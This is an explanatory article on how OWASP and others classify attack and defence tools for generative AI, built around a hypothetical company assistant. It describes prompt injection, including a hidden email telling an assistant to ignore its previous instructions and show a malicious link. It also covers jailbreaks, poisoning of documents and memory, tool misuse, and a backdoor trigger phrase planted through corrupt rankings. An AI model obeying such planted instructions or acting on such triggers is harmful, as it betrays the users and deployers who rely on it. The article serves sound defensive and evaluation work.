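# Taxonomies of red-team and blue-team tools for generative AI security

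## What attack and defence tools for generative AI are, and what a taxonomy of them does

Red-team and blue-team tools for generative AI are software for attacking and defending systems built on models that produce text, images or audio. A red-team tool attacks such a system, or helps testers do so, to find its weaknesses. A blue-team tool prevents, detects or limits attacks, or helps repair the damage. A tool taxonomy classifies these tools, or what they must be able to do. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security, issued one in 2026 that covers red, blue and purple team capabilities.

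The tools exist largely because people working by hand could not keep up. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) write in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that the growing number and complexity of those products made fully manual testing impractical. The team therefore built PyRIT, an open-source Python framework that automates part of the work.

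### A company assistant and the attacks on it

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant built around a large language model (LLM), which takes text in and produces text. When an employee asks a question, the assistant searches a store of company documents and copies the passages it finds into the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The assistant can also call tools to read and send email, look up customer records and issue refunds. It reaches these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting a model to outside systems. It also has a persistent memory, a file of notes from earlier conversations that it reads at the start of later ones.

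Tools and memory make the assistant an agent. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a guide from the security vendor Cycode, defines an agent as software that plans, holds memory, calls tools and acts in other systems with delegated authority.

An AI assistant's model receives everything the assistant reads as text, and language models often fail to tell the operator's instructions from the data they are supposed to work on. Prompt injection exploits this with input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. The attacker can type the instruction into the chat (direct prompt injection) or put it into something the assistant will read later, such as a web page or a document (indirect prompt injection). In an example from Bullwinkel and colleagues, a scammer emails a user whose assistant summarises the inbox. The scammer hides text in the email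 instructing the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and show a malicious link. The user, who typed nothing unusual, may click on it.

A jailbreak is an instruction carefully worded to get a model to do something its safety training should make it refuse, such as writing a convincing scam script. A prompt injection, by contrast, may ask for something harmless in itself, such as sending an email, that the user never wanted.

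Data poisoning means corrupting the data that a system learns from or draws on. An attacker may tamper with a model's training data, but the company assistant's document store is an easier target, since anyone who can edit a page in it can influence the assistant's answers. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a public guide to testing methods, lists a wiki edit, a shared-drive upload and a ticket comment among the realistic routes. An attacker can also poison persistent memory, and the effect can outlast the conversation in which it was planted.

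In tool misuse, an agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully because a request was ambiguous, the agent's permissions were too broad or someone had poisoned its input. For example, the assistant might refund an order that nobody returned. Attacks can also combine, as when a sentence in a planted document (data poisoning) acts as an indirect prompt injection and leads the assistant to issue a refund (tool misuse). The tools themselves may also be malicious. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) cites an exploit involving GitHub's MCP connection as a case of attackers reaching an agent through the components it loads while running.

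### Red, blue and purple teams

The colours come from Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran for the United States military in the early 1960s. Red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. Computer security later borrowed the terms. *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a red team as a group authorised to emulate an adversary's attack on an organisation. The blue team defends the organisation's systems against that attack, typically over a significant period and in realistic working conditions.

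Both definitions describe people. A red-team tool does some of a red team's work, usually the repetitive part, so buying one does not give a company a red team. The term "red team" also has a broader meaning in AI. Microsoft's red team plays both attackers and ordinary users who run into a failure by accident, and it looks for harmful content as well as data theft.

In purple teaming, the red and blue teams work together. Packt's *Understanding purple team exercises* describes an exercise in which the two teams emulate an adversary, watch how the security controls perform and respond in real time. The interaction between the teams matters more in this exercise than the detection software. For an AI system, the teams change a defence after each finding and then test it again. For example, a tester hides an instruction in a wiki page, and the assistant emails a customer record to an outside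 address. The defenders remove the assistant's permission to send mail outside the company. The tester then tries again, aiming for an internal mailing list that has outside subscribers. Without such an arrangement, a finding can easily be reported but not fixed. At Microsoft, for instance, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them.

### Deciding whether an attack worked

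A red-team tool that sends thousands of attacks needs an automatic way to tell which ones succeeded. The evaluator, which many researchers call a judge, makes that decision. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function that takes the harmful request and the system's response and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The evaluator can be a person, a search for particular words, or a second language model with grading instructions. When the target is an agent, the evaluator often has to check more than the text. For example, it should check the outgoing mail to determine whether the company assistant leaked a record.

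The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the evaluator counts as successes. If testers send the assistant 200 poisoned emails and the evaluator marks 30 as successes, the rate is 15%. Many published attack success rates instead measure the share of attack goals that the tester reached at least once in several tries. If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A request that works one time in a hundred has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries.

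Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own jailbreak method and 0.31 for a rival on the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the 0.89 came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the 0.31 came from a single response. The two figures therefore do not show which method is better.

Errors by the evaluator can distort the rate as well. Let α be the true probability of success, TPR the share of real successes that the evaluator recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. The rate it reports will then be, on average:

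TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

An evaluator's errors can make one system look markedly safer than another when both are equally vulnerable. For example, attacks might succeed half the time on each of two systems, and an evaluator might judge 80% of the attacks on each correctly. If it recognises 90% of the successful attacks on the first system and wrongly flags 30% of the failed ones, it will report a 60% success rate. If those figures are 76% and 16% on the second system, it will report 46%.

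### Lists of threats

A threat taxonomy classifies attacks or risks. The most detailed one for AI is ATLAS, a knowledge base kept by MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government. MITRE (2023) modelled it on ATT&CK, its older and widely used catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. ATLAS sorts attacks into tactics, the stages of an attack, and techniques, the methods an attacker uses at each stage. The May 2026 release has 16 tactics and about 101 techniques, or about 170 counting sub-techniques, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, so these counts will soon be out of date. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that one project with industry partners, much of it on agents and language models, helped update ATLAS and expand it with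 more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques.

OWASP's Top 10 lists are much shorter and are meant for setting priorities. The list for LLM applications reached its third version in August 2026. The list for agentic applications dates from December 2025 and covers what can go wrong when a model takes actions. The two lists are independent, so entries on the same row of the table do not correspond.

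| No. | LLM applications (2026) | Agentic applications |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Identity and privilege abuse |
| 4 | Supply chain risks | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Unexpected code execution |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Memory and context poisoning |
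| 7 | Misinformation | Insecure inter-agent communication |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Cascading failures |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Human-agent trust exploitation |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Rogue agents |

Excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third, means that an assistant has more functions, permissions or freedom than its task requires. Unbounded consumption is use without limits, which lets an attacker run up costs or take the service down.

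OWASP orders its LLM list partly by expert judgement. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection, which ranks first, would not make the top ten if OWASP had ranked by recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because companies fight injection hard, so fewer clean cases reach public databases. That is plausible, but the incident counts cannot confirm it, since a threat that defenders contain and one that seldom occurs leave similar records. Buyers can use the ranking to see what practitioners worry about most, but not to judge how often attacks occur.

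### From threats to tools

A team can read all these lists and still not know which tools to buy. Prompt injection is a single entry on the LLM list, but the company assistant needs three kinds of test for it. Testers have to send injections through the chat, both in single messages and over long conversations, because a system that resists on the first turn may comply by the tenth. They also have to plant an instruction in a document and load it through the company's real pipeline. They should confirm that the search finds the document before checking whether the model obeys the instruction, or they will not know which part failed. Finally, they have to send forged tool calls directly to the software that controls access to the refund system, since a rule that exists only in the model's instructions will not stop an injection. OWASP AI Exchange recommends all of these. A tool that sends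 ready-made prompts to a chat window does only the first kind of test.

Defence tools have the same problem. OWASP's advice on prompt injection is to assume that the model will eventually obey the wrong instruction, and to restrict what it may do and where its output may go. A filter that screens incoming messages for suspicious wording does neither, but its seller can truthfully list "prompt injection" on the data sheet. So can the seller of the chat-window tester, even though that product looks for weaknesses and the filter tries to block attacks. A single defence can also address several risks. For example, a strict limit on refunds reduces the harm from goal hijack, tool misuse and excessive agency.

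Threat taxonomies partly cover tools. ATLAS includes mitigations (35, according to EC-Council, a training and certification body), and some of them name classes of technology. MITRE is also preparing code that imitates attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots, for use in its attack-emulation tool Caldera. But a mitigation is a measure to take, and it doesn't specify which products carry it out or how well. OWASP covers products in a separate directory of security solutions, and OWASP (2026) announced an expanded version of it together with the new LLM list. Users can view the directory by generative AI security, agentic security or red teaming.

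Tool taxonomies have three jobs, and the most basic is to supply a common vocabulary. Even specialists use the basic terms loosely. For example, Microsoft's red team describes one of its cases as jailbreaking a model that reads images, by overlaying a picture with malicious text instructions, but classifies the method under the ATLAS technique for prompt injection. ATLAS has a separate technique for jailbreaks, which the team uses for a different case. Terms for tools are also used loosely, and "red teaming" can mean an automatic scan or a long exercise by a group of specialists. The consultancy Thoughtworks writes in its *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) that, in its experience, teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. That remark concerns threats, but buyers comparing products have a similar problem when two sellers use one word for different things.

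A taxonomy also helps buyers compare similar tools, for example by grouping chat-window testers together and separating them from filters. This does not make the sellers' figures comparable, because two testers in the same category may still count attempts differently or rely on evaluators with different error rates.

Tool taxonomies should also expose gaps. OWASP AI Exchange asks testers to report every threat category they did not test and to treat the omission as a finding. A team can apply the same rule to its tools. For example, a company that compares its chat-window tester and input filter with a full list of capabilities will see that neither one tests its assistant's memory or checks the assistant's tool calls. The company cannot tell from the list alone whether anyone sells a tool that does.

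## OWASP's classification of red, blue and purple team capabilities

OWASP (2026) announced a taxonomy for red teaming generative AI systems and agents in March 2026. Despite its name, it covers defence as well as attack. It lists capabilities by lifecycle stage, and a company can use the list to find gaps in its tools. A capability is something a team must be able to do, such as sustaining an attack on an assistant through a long conversation, whichever product or person does it.

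OWASP deals with the products in separate documents. Its *Solutions Landscape* web page introduces the taxonomy as the foundation for guides and cheat sheets that map how particular tools and platforms cover each capability.

### Needs before products

Scott Clinton, co-chair of OWASP's GenAI Security Project, told the software security company ReversingLabs that a working group first looked at the roles of red, blue and purple teams and identified the capabilities they need. The taxonomy lists these capabilities. OWASP then applied the taxonomy to a community-sourced list of products that meet some or all of the criteria. This survey of products is a separate document, which OWASP calls a landscape.

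The two documents work like a table with a row for each capability and a column for each product. A buyer compares two products by reading along a row, and a row with no marks is a coverage gap. A year later, the buyer can keep the rows, replace the columns and repeat the evaluation. OWASP claims that this separation allows consistent comparison, clearer gap analysis and repeatable evaluation.

Listing needs before products matters most for finding gaps. Suppose the company with the assistant based its categories on the two products it owns, the chat-window tester and the input filter. It would get "prompt testing" and "prompt filtering", and neither category could be empty, because the company created each one to fit a product. Only a list that starts from the company's needs would include a row for testing the assistant's memory, which neither product does.

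OWASP's *AI Security Solutions Landscape*, a web page that appears to be an earlier form of its product directory, uses some capability labels that name something a team wants done, such as "Adversarial Testing" and "Data Leakage Protection", and others that name a type of product, such as "LLM Guardrails" and "LLM Enabled Web Application Firewall". To stop the assistant from paying refunds that nobody is owed, the company could install a guardrail or a firewall, or it could build a limit into the refund system. If the requirement is written as "LLM Guardrails", a company that chose the limit will seem to have a gap, even though the limit may well be the strongest of the three because it holds even when the model follows an attacker's instructions.

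The same page lists stages and capabilities separately. Its entry for Pillar Security, a commercial platform, has eight lifecycle stages and about 20 capability labels but does not show which capabilities the product offers at which stage. The taxonomy avoids this problem by arranging capabilities by stage.

### One capability, several products

Multi-turn adversarial testing is a good test case for the principle. For the company assistant, the need might be stated without naming a product or technique: attack the assistant over several messages, choose each message based on the last reply, and report the turn at which the attack succeeded.

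Quite different products could meet the same criterion. OWASP's *AI Security Landscape*, the current online directory, lists HiveTrace Red, an open-source framework that offers multi-turn attack simulation. The vendor Straiker sells Ascend AI, which uses attacking agents. Straiker's chief architect writes in *Three Landscapes, One Security Shift* (Modalavalasa, 2026) that these agents probe a target's reasoning and the limits on its tools across multi-turn sessions, and that every exploit they find becomes a new test case. A patient human tester could do the same job much more slowly. These options differ in price, labour and design, but they belong in the same row. The marks in that row would record only claims until someone tried the products.

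The directory's entry for NeuralTrust's Generative Application Firewall also mentions multi-turn attacks. The product inspects prompts, responses and tool interactions to block such attacks. A buyer who searched the directory for "multi-turn" would find both an attack tool and a defence tool. They would be in different parts of the taxonomy because one meets a red-team need and the other a blue-team need.

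The principle works only if the capabilities are narrow enough. On the older listing page, at least seven products carry the label "Adversarial Testing", among them the open-source Infosys Responsible AI Toolkit and commercial platforms from CalypsoAI and Dynamo AI. Four of the seven also carry "LLM Guardrails". A buyer cannot learn from the "Adversarial Testing" label whether a product can carry an attack through a conversation or only send single prompts. Two testers could agree on whether a product meets the narrower wording above, but they could easily disagree on whether it does "adversarial testing". Capabilities can also be too narrow. A row for one named attack technique would fit only the products that use it, and the list would again describe how products work.

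The older page has no capability labels for garak, an open-source scanner, or for the Adversa AI Red Teaming Platform. Both are made to attack models, so their blank cells probably mean that nobody filled in that part of the entry. A table of this kind should distinguish "no" from "not recorded".

### The grid, stage by stage

The rows of the table below are the nine stages named in OWASP's directory. The entries come from *The OWASP AI Red Teaming Landscape* (Dror, 2026), which describes the red-teaming landscape that OWASP built on the taxonomy. Dror writes for Lasso Security, a vendor that presents its own product as an implementation of OWASP's model. He mixes OWASP's content with his company's views, so the table gives his reading rather than OWASP's wording. He explicitly assigns tasks to the red and blue teams only at the data stage. For the other stages, the table places each task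 by its purpose. A dash means that he describes no task for that team.

| Stage | Red team | Blue team | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope & Plan | – | – | Identify assets, map the attack surface, write attack scenarios, link risks to controls |
| Augment & Fine-Tune Data | Introduce hostile data and observe the system | Protect data integrity, track where data came from, enforce rules on its use | Feed findings about data into continuous monitoring |
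| Develop & Experiment | Try prompt injection, jailbreaks and manipulation of an agent's logic | Scan code, validate plugins, secure infrastructure | Work at the same time in a shared environment |
| Test & Evaluate | Run multi-turn attacks, chains of prompts and attacks on protocols | Measure defences in normal use and under attack | Set thresholds for success |
| Release | – | – | – |
| Deploy | – | Run AI firewalls, enforce policies, monitor in real time | – |
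| Operate | Attack continuously with autonomous agents and fuzzing | – | Use each attack to improve the defences |
| Monitor | – | Collect records of behaviour and detect anomalies | – |
| Govern | – | – | Keep audit trails, report to executives, check compliance |

**Scope & Plan.** The two teams first work out what they have to protect. For the company assistant, that means the document store, the mailbox, the customer records, the refund system, the memory file and every MCP connection. They then write attack paths that testers can run later. For example, a tester might edit a wiki page, ask a question that retrieves it, and see whether a refund goes out. Dror's own examples for agents are a malicious tool whose output redirects an agent, and a compromised sub-agent that spreads harm to the agents it works with. He sees linking each risk to the control that addresses it as the main value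 of this stage. Without that link, a company can easily end up with defenses that don't address the risks it tested for.

**Augment & Fine-Tune Data.** Poisoned data seldom causes an immediate failure. Its effects may appear only under particular conditions. A planted page about refunds, for example, does nothing until someone asks about refunds, so ordinary validation can easily miss it. The red team therefore plants its own hostile pages, while the blue team records who changed each page and when. Dror also includes the documents an assistant retrieves and the tool descriptions the model reads to decide when to use each tool. The stage's name fits these cases poorly, since the company never trained a model. Employees edit its documents every day, so the company has to repeat this work long after launch.

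**Develop & Experiment.** Developers still need to scan their code and check their plugins, but these checks cannot show how an agent will behave when someone tries to mislead it. The red team examines the order in which the agent calls its tools and the limits on what it may decide for itself. When several agents work together, the red team also looks for ways one could gain permissions it should not have. In a shared environment, the blue team can change a defence during the attack instead of waiting for the red team's report.

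**Test & Evaluate.** A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so teams need an attack success rate rather than a single pass or fail. They also have to measure how the defences affect normal use, because a filter that blocked every email would stop all the poisoned ones but make the assistant useless. Sensible thresholds for the company would cover both attacks and normal use. For example, at most one of 200 poisoned emails may cause a leak, and at least 198 of 200 ordinary emails must get through. Dror mentions thresholds and performance indicators but gives no values, and the right ones depend on how serious a failure would be.

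OWASP lists 23 products under the Release stage, the fewest of the nine stages. Modalavalasa includes release among the stages that OWASP's red-teaming landscape covers but describes no tasks for it, and Dror does not discuss the stage.

**Deploy.** Once the assistant is in use, real attackers can exploit its tools, redirect its work or try to gain permissions, often in ways that nobody tested. The blue team needs controls that act while the system is running. An AI firewall inspects a model's inputs and outputs, and policy enforcement blocks actions that break a rule. Both must work fast enough to stop an action before it takes effect. For example, a refund check that finishes after the money has gone can only record the theft. Dror describes attacks at this stage at length but assigns the red team no tasks.

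**Operate, Monitor and Govern.** Dror treats these three together. The assistant keeps changing after launch as the company connects new tools and adds documents, and each change can introduce a weakness that earlier tests could not have found. Testing therefore continues, using autonomous attacking agents and fuzzing, which automatically sends a system large numbers of varied or malformed inputs. Monitoring may also reveal odd behavior that no test had produced, such as a burst of refunds at three in the morning. The audit trail then lets the company reconstruct what happened and show an auditor what it changed.

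The two vendors' accounts differ on where monitoring and governance belong. Dror puts them at the end of the cycle, while Modalavalasa describes them as running through all the other stages. The second arrangement seems more useful for a company drawing up requirements, because an audit trail that starts after launch cannot show who approved the assistant's access to the refund system. Modalavalasa's account begins at fine-tuning and experimentation, so Dror is the only source for the planning stage.

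### Three capabilities for the company assistant

The company can place its needs on the grid. The first need, testing whether a planted document can make the assistant issue a refund, is a red-team capability. Dror counts retrieved documents under Augment & Fine-Tune Data, so by his description the test belongs there. The same attack also appears under Test & Evaluate, where the company measures how often it works.

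The company's second need is to check every refund against a limit before paying it. This is a blue-team capability under Deploy, and it is needed for as long as the assistant operates. The company could meet this requirement by buying a product or by changing a few lines in its refund software.

Finally, the company removed the assistant's permission to send mail outside, and it needs to rerun the attack that led to the change. This retesting belongs to both teams and fits naturally under Operate. No single product supplies it completely. A tool can store the attack and repeat it every night, but someone has to read the result, and someone with authority over the mail settings has to act on it.

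Vendors nevertheless offer purple teaming as a product feature. Dror describes Lasso's platform this way, saying that every attack it detects helps to update guardrails, refine policies and tune detection. This covers the step from finding an attack to improving the defence, but he does not say whether the product then reruns the attack, which would show a team whether the new defence works. A buyer who had already listed retesting as a requirement would know to ask about it.

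### From one landscape to three

According to Clinton, readers of OWASP's first Top 10 for LLM applications wanted to know which open-source or commercial products could help, which risks those products covered, and how the new risks would change the work of development teams. OWASP answered with the *LLM and Generative AI Security Solutions Landscape*, dated 24 October 2024, a reference guide for readers ranging from developers and data scientists to heads of security. The first edition identified fewer than 30 solutions. A cheat sheet for the first quarter of 2025 followed.

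OWASP's *Solutions Reference Guide Q2_Q3’25*, published on 4 November 2025, set out a lifecycle for building and running LLM applications, with security practices for each stage. It also covered newer types of product, such as LLM firewalls and AI security posture management (software that looks for weaknesses in how an organisation has set up its AI systems). This single guide still included both agentic systems and red-teaming methods.

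On 17 March 2026, OWASP published separate landscapes for LLM applications and agentic AI. It announced both two days later, along with its new red-teaming taxonomy. The red-teaming landscape, which applies that taxonomy to products, is dated 9 April. OWASP's *AI Security Solutions Initiative* is responsible for defining the development lifecycle, publishing the landscapes and maintaining the directory and taxonomies. A separate OWASP publication, the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, explains how to carry out an evaluation in eight phases.

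The expanded directory that OWASP announced on 2 September 2026 has 145 entries for LLM applications, 84 for agentic AI and 39 for red teaming, a total of 268. The licence counts, 238 commercial and 40 open source, total 278. Either total is roughly nine times the number of solutions in the first edition. Some companies, including Veza and NeuralTrust, have several entries, so there are fewer sellers than entries. The stage counts add up to 568, so each entry has about two claimed stages on average. OWASP reviews submissions for accuracy and says the directory is neither complete nor an endorsement.

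A survey of this market goes out of date quickly. On its pages for the March landscapes, OWASP promises quarterly updates, while Clinton mentions two or three a year. The combined edition for the second and third quarters of 2025 fits his figure better. Because OWASP separates needs from products, it only has to change the landscape when a vendor launches a product or buys a competitor. The taxonomy needs revision only when teams need to do something new.

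### Why agents and red teaming have their own landscapes

OWASP's *AI Security Solutions Landscape For LLM and Gen AI Apps Q2 2026* (2026) follows the Top 10 for LLM applications, while its *AI Security Solutions Landscape for Agentic AI Q2 2026* (2026) follows a separate guide to agentic threats and mitigations. A product that stops an application from mishandling a model's output may do nothing to stop one agent from deceiving another. If a single survey combined both lists, a high score on the first could obscure this gap.

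Modalavalasa bases his case for the split on who decides what happens next. With a chatbot, a person reads the answer and chooses whether to act on it. An agent acts across several systems, and nobody reviews each step. He argues that checks on a model's inputs and outputs suit the chatbot and miss much of what can go wrong with the agent. In his account, the agentic landscape adds four areas that are largely absent from the LLM one:

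- **Orchestration of several agents.** A malicious instruction that reaches one agent can pass to the others, so a defence has to trace it from agent to agent.
- **Tools at runtime.** An outside tool can start behaving differently while its interface stays the same, and a scan of the company's own code will find nothing.
- **Memory and context.** An agent that keeps notes between sessions can reveal one user's information to another.
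- **Behavioural drift.** A change to a prompt, a tool's settings or a knowledge base can alter what an agent does, though nobody has released new code.

The first two areas support his argument well, since they arise from agents acting through tools and through one another. The last two are less distinctive. A simple chatbot that answers from company documents will also change when somebody edits them, although he calls tracking drift a requirement unique to agentic systems. A chatbot without tools can also keep a memory. But an agent can act on a bad note in its memory or an altered document, for example by issuing a refund. Modalavalasa also has a commercial interest in the distinction, as Straiker sells security for agents and appears in all three landscapes.

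OWASP's *AI Security Solutions Landscape For AI and Agentic Red Teaming Q2 2026* (2026) justifies its focus on red teaming on the grounds that traditional application security is no longer enough, citing risks such as prompt injection, the escalation of an agent's privileges and emergent behaviours that keep changing throughout a system's life. Clinton explains it more practically, saying that people in the community wanted to know which products were best suited to red teaming AI applications and agents, and how they could use AI to speed up the work.

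They might have had trouble finding out because the older listing page puts HarmBench, CyberSecEval, Mindgard and garak under a single stage, Test & Evaluate. A reader could see that all four are for testing but learn little about how they differ. Filing red teaming under one stage also suggests that a team can finish it before release, an idea Modalavalasa particularly objects to. While a team is testing an agent, an outside tool may change its behaviour, someone may connect a new MCP server, or another department may modify an agent further along the chain. The results of a quarterly test then describe an outdated version of the system. He concludes that attacks on agents have to run continuously, which is the service Straiker sells. But the company that runs the assistant could check his premise itself by counting how often the assistant's tools and documents change between two tests.

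Some products span more than one landscape. The directory labels Straiker's platform "Agentic" and Alice's WonderSuite "GenAI LLM", though both offer red teaming along with guardrails. It labels Dynamo AI's AgentWarden "Red Teaming", though the product also lets security teams enforce policies while an agent runs. A buyer who wants an attack tool and looks only at the 39 red-teaming entries will therefore miss some candidates.

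## Sorting tools by stage of development

OWASP arranges its capabilities by lifecycle stage, but it could have sorted them by type of attack or by the part of the system they protect. The argument for using stages has three premises:

1. Weaknesses enter a system at different stages.
2. Different people are responsible for the system at different stages.
3. The cost of repairing a weakness depends on the stage.

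If all three premises are true, a stage label tells a buyer when to use a tool, who should run it and how much an early test could save. Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026) hold versions of all three in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*. They built their model from earlier literature and took no measurements, so support for the premises has to come from elsewhere.

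### Where weaknesses enter

*Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) sorts 529 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in the software behind language models. About 7% were in the data layer, 43% in the model layer and 50% in the application layer, so the premise holds for software flaws. The figures are of little use for assessing poisoned data, because the catalogue lists defects in published software, not problems such as a false page in a company's wiki. The paper includes only four vulnerabilities in plugins and tool-calling frameworks, but it came out in early 2025, a few months after MCP appeared.

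A weakness may enter at one stage and be found at another. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) traces vulnerabilities from introduction through discovery and fixing to disclosure. Suppose an attacker edits the company's wiki in March, the assistant pays the first false refund in April and a tester finds the page in May. A tool that detects such pages could be sorted by the stage where the weakness entered, where it did harm or where the tool ran. Dror's account of OWASP's stages uses more than one of these criteria. He puts hostile documents under the data stage, where the weakness enters, and AI firewalls under Deploy, where the product runs.

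OWASP's AI Exchange uses a coarser division, between development-time threats and threats to running applications, but still lists model poisoning under both.

### Who is responsible

Batzolis and colleagues identify three points at which responsibility passes from one party to another: when data engineers give their data to the model developers, when the developers release the finished model for distribution, and when a deployer puts it to use. The deployer then has to arrange human oversight, keep logs and tell users that they are dealing with AI, usually without being able to see how the provider trained the model.

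The company with the assistant is a deployer, so it has no use for a tool that inspects a provider's training data, which the provider will not hand over. A buyer can learn this from a stage label, but cannot always tell from the label who should run a red-team tool. *Red Teaming for Gen AI Harms*, a paper from the British communications regulator Ofcom, notes that either model developers or deployers may lead an exercise, once or at several points.

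Three handovers divide the lifecycle into only four parts, so this premise supports only a coarse classification. Within the company, responsibility often depends on the component rather than the stage. For example, the finance department controls the refund limit while the company plans, runs and shuts down the assistant.

Regulation makes the division between provider and deployer more important. Batzolis and colleagues sorted 33 requirements from the EU AI Act, NIST's risk management framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. Of the 11 that apply to data and model development, ten govern decisions, such as which data to collect. All 22 that apply to later stages call for evidence, such as logs and incident reports. A company could therefore meet every later requirement with a model whose training data nobody had checked. The researchers acknowledge that other analysts might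 place some requirements differently, but they expect the pattern to hold.

### Whether late repairs cost more

Batzolis and colleagues also claim that choices about data and training are difficult or impossible to reverse once training ends, and that controls added at deployment can rarely make up for a compromised model. This is plausible, since a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) cannot be edited like a document. But the paper includes no figures on how much time or money repairs took.

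One small experiment shows that some late repairs take little work. In *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) attacked a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company and read customers' emails. They wrote 50 hostile prompts and ran each three times. They then stripped the markup from retrieved documents and placed markers around email text so that the model could tell it from instructions. The attack success rate fell from 80% to 15% without retraining.

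They tested one chatbot in a sandbox and reported no attacks adapted to the new defences. Some of their figures must also be rounded, because 75% of the 30 runs in a category would be 22.5 attacks. Still, a fall of that size suggests that the repair had some effect.

The repair was easy because the weakness lay in how the application put together the model's input. A backdoor in the weights, which makes the model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger, would have been harder to repair. The difficulty of a repair seems to depend at least as much on which part of the system contains the weakness as on how late someone finds it. Deleting a planted wiki page takes a minute before or after launch, but after launch the company may also have refunds to recover. Early tests are worth running because they can prevent that loss, and because a provider has few easy options once a weakness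 is in the weights.

### Seven stages

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) divides the lifecycle into seven stages and describes what a red team should examine at each. The right-hand column of the table shows how the paper's questions apply to the company assistant.

| Stage | What the red team examines | Question for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Whether AI is needed, and what it must never do | Should an assistant issue refunds at all? |
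| Design | How components might interact unexpectedly | Can text from an email reach the refund tool? |
| Data | Collection, access, bias and poisoning | Who can edit the wiki? |
| Development | Code, third-party libraries and training | Who wrote the MCP software we are installing? |
| Deployment | Real users, heavy load and failed updates | Does the refund check still work when the service is overloaded? |
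| Maintenance | Drift, monitoring and response to incidents | Would anyone notice refunds slowly rising? |
| Retirement | Leftover data, access and dependencies | Who deletes the memory file and closes the mailbox account? |

Majumdar and colleagues call this work macro-level, or system, red teaming. Micro-level red teaming tests the model by itself to find the limits of what it can do and the risks that might appear in use. In their view, most AI red teaming stays at the micro level and so misses failures that arise when models, users and other software interact.

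A provider can test a model by itself during development and again during maintenance, after retraining it, so the two levels do not correspond to early and late stages. The distinction still matters to buyers, because they can use a scanner to attack a model but not to decide whether their company should let an assistant pay refunds. Majumdar and colleagues list tools for system-level work among the unsolved problems. If a tool taxonomy used their seven stages, the inception row would probably be almost empty. That would not mean a product is missing, since managers, lawyers and engineers can do most of the work in a meeting.

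### Thirty-two stages

Batzolis and colleagues divide the lifecycle much more finely, into 32 stages across four layers: Data (six stages), Model (nine), Distribution (five), and Application (twelve). The Application layer ends with decommissioning, when old access keys may still work and an attacker may claim the name of a retired model.

They draw a boundary wherever a change in one of three things materially alters the security concerns:

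- **Threat actors.** A person hired to label data can corrupt the labels directly, while an outsider has to plant material and hope that someone collects it.
- **Exposed artifacts.** An attacker may be able to reach a dataset at one stage and a finished model file at another.
- **Access.** The privileges and login checks that stand between the attacker and the artifact can differ.

By this rule, packaging a model and signing it are separate stages. Signing attaches a cryptographic mark that shows whether anyone has altered the file. A thief who steals the signing key can make a tampered model look genuine, however carefully the developers packaged the original. The researchers present the rule as a guide to judgement, and two analysts who applied it could still count different numbers of stages.

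They make a similar complaint about several older schemes. They say that NIST AI 100-2, the institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, has only two phases and treats everything before deployment as training, so a reader cannot separate attacks on data labelling from attacks on alignment or distribution.

They call MITRE ATLAS indispensable as threat intelligence, but say that because it is organized by the steps of an attack, it suits people hunting for intruders better than people assigning responsibilities across a lifecycle. They also say it omits decommissioning.

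This criticism is fair for the ATLAS tactics but less fair for the mitigations. MITRE tags each mitigation with one or more of six lifecycle phases, from "Business and Data Understanding" to "Monitoring and Maintenance". None of the six is retirement, but one mitigation includes decommissioning agents a company no longer needs.

### One case of poisoned data

Batzolis and colleagues illustrate their rule with two kinds of training that other schemes often merge. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model on pairs of instructions and good answers. In alignment, as the paper uses the word, people rank several answers to the same request. Developers then train a separate reward model to predict the rankings and use its scores to train the main model further.

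Suppose a provider's model has learned to approve any refund when a message contains the phrase "as agreed by phone". A scheme with a single training stage would classify this as poisoned training data, and the provider might buy a scanner that searches training text for suspicious instructions. The scanner could well find the problem if someone had added instruction pairs that grant a refund whenever the phrase appears. But a dishonest evaluator might have ranked "I have issued your refund" above "Please send proof of purchase" whenever the phrase appeared. The ranking is corrupt, but both answers look like ordinary customer service. To find it, the provider would need a tool that compares each evaluator's choices with those of other evaluators.

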